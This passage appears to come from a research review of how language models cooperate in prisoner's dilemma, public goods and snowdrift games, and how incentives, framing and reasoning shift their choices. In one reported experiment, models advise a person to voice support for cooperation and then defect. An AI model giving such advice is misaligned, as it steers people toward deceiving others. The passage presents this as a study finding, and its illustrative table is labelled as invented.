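Cooperation this low is less surprising given the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which requires defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. They also had every model except the non-reasoning Gemini write out a chain of thought, so Gemini is their only clean case of a recent model that defects without reasoning first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

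Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. On the scale below, 0% is what the players earn when everyone defects and 100% is what they earn when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement added to the game | Average earnings on this scale |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of their past play and their partners' play | 23% |
| New partners, with a record of their own past play only | 32% |
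| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on the players' actions | 80% |

The models cooperated again because the incentives changed. The reason they gave most often under these arrangements was still their own payoff, which fits an agent that calculates what is best for itself. The models can therefore cooperate even though they defected in the single games, but their cooperation under a contract does not show that they care about the other players.

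The level of cooperation also depends on how a prompt presents the game. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), most models chose the selfish equilibrium in 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also pushed models toward self-interested choices. An experimenter who uses a bare payoff table to avoid framing may therefore get so little cooperation that no frame could lower it further.

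*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time in repeated games. People's contributions in public goods games usually fall over time, but in the game used in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less.

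### A reminder about the long run

Adding a sentence can change how a reasoning model plays, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Some programs were generous and tended to return cooperation, while others were extortionate and exploited it. In one condition, the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total score.

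Each model's score was its cooperation with generous partners minus its cooperation with extortionate ones. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the score rose from 53 to 80 percentage points with the reminder. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, it went from −12 to −10. The paper's summary table shows a larger rise for reasoning models, from 29 to 80 points, because the first figure is an average of three models and the second is for Qwen3-8B alone.

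The original prompt already included the instruction to maximise total score, so the reminder added no new goal. Jung and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoff of a single round and ignored the effect of its choice on later rounds. They think the reminder led the model to account for those later rounds.

Looking ahead explains why Qwen3-8B cooperated more with the more generous partner, but not why its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed with or without the reminder. The program's published probabilities imply that constant cooperation with the more generous partner earns 3 points a round, compared with about 2.2 for constant defection, so a player who cares only about the total should cooperate more with it. But constant cooperation also earns more against the harsher extortionist, at about 1.9 points a round compared with 1. With extortionate partners,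 Qwen3-8B behaved more like a person who refuses to reward exploitation than like an agent maximising its score.

The experiment by Jung and colleagues shows that a reasoning model can be sensitive to a sentence that changes neither the payoffs nor the stated goal. It does not show that reasoning caused the response, because they tested the sentence on only one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, and the two models, Llama and Qwen, also differ in other ways.

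### Whether reasoning removes sensitivity to wording

Results from the newest models in these tests show the same trend. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B with reasoning switched on. The models advised a person who had to choose between "action 1" (cooperating) and "action 2". The prompt gave the percentage of the community that considered each action good.

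In both games, each player gains $3 if at least one of the two cooperates, and those who cooperate share the cost. When the cost is $4.50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is $1.50, the game is a snowdrift game, in which a selfish player should cooperate only if the chance that the other player cooperates is below two-thirds.

When the prompt gave only the snowdrift game and the community's views, the models recommended cooperation less often as community support for it grew, and cooperation collapsed at about 67% support. The models seem to have treated those views as a forecast of what the other player would do. When Klingborg and colleagues added that the person being advised cared about money, matching words with actions and conforming to the community, cooperation tended to rise with community support.

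In the prisoner's dilemma, the models almost never recommended cooperation without the added text, whatever the community thought. A researcher who used only this game and the shorter prompt would have missed how strongly the same models respond to community beliefs. With the added text, the models recommended cooperation more often once more than half the community supported it, but only when the prompt did not also ask which belief the person should express. When the prompt did ask this, the models recommended voicing support for cooperation and then defecting.

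The added text gives the person new aims, so it isn't a pure change of frame. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to one by comparing standard, moral and risk-based descriptions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. The largest difference in cooperation between descriptions was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 9-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not significant. The format of the agent's persona mattered far more. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of a persona and 23.0% with a descriptive version of the same persona. A framing test could therefore start with cooperation near its maximum or well below it, depending on which version it used.

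Reasoning also seems to weaken some responses. Cherep and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed defaults less when it reasoned more. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, emotional cues had no significant effect on the three reasoning models, although the models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reasoning may help a model ignore details irrelevant to its goal while leaving it sensitive to text that changes how it understands the goal or the game, but these experiments differ too much to establish this.

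A model's reasoning can also introduce a frame that is not in the prompt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), o3 and GPT-5-mini began to write about trading and bargaining in a task with no market, where they lost nothing by sharing. People cooperate less when instructions describe a market, and market language in a model's own reasoning might similarly make it less cooperative in its next decision.

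Most of these studies cannot show whether reasoning removes sensitivity to framing or only lowers cooperation in every frame. Li and Shirado varied reasoning but not the frame. Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors changed the story for one ordinary model and one reasoning model, so the effect of reasoning cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between the models. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini with and without reasoning, but they varied the incentives instead of the frame. Ye and colleagues varied the frame but kept the amount of reasoning the same.

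A better test would run the same model in both frames, with reasoning on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses a similar design outside social dilemmas. It switches thinking on and off within the same model and includes pairs of paraphrased scenarios. The next table shows three invented results for a give-take experiment.

| | Give-some | Take-some | Odds of cooperating, give-some relative to take-some |
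|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90% | 70% | 3.9 times as high |
| Reasoning on, result A | 20% | 5% | 4.8 times as high |
| Reasoning on, result B | 20% | 20% | the same |
| Reasoning on, result C | 0% | 0% | unknown |

In result A, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the frame affects the odds at least as much as before. Reasoning has lowered cooperation without removing the framing effect. In result B, the framing effect is gone. Many current models would probably produce result C in a one-shot game with explicit payoffs, but that result cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

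The experimenter can avoid result C by reducing what players lose by cooperating until some answers rise above zero. In the 80-token game, raising the return per token from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts a player's loss on each token contributed from 0.6 units to 0.1 and raises the combined gain to the other three players from 1.2 units to 2.7. A purely selfish player should still free ride, but a player would now cooperate if he valued the others' earnings just 4% as much as his own, instead of 50%. A gap between the frames could therefore appear even if players cared only slightly about others.
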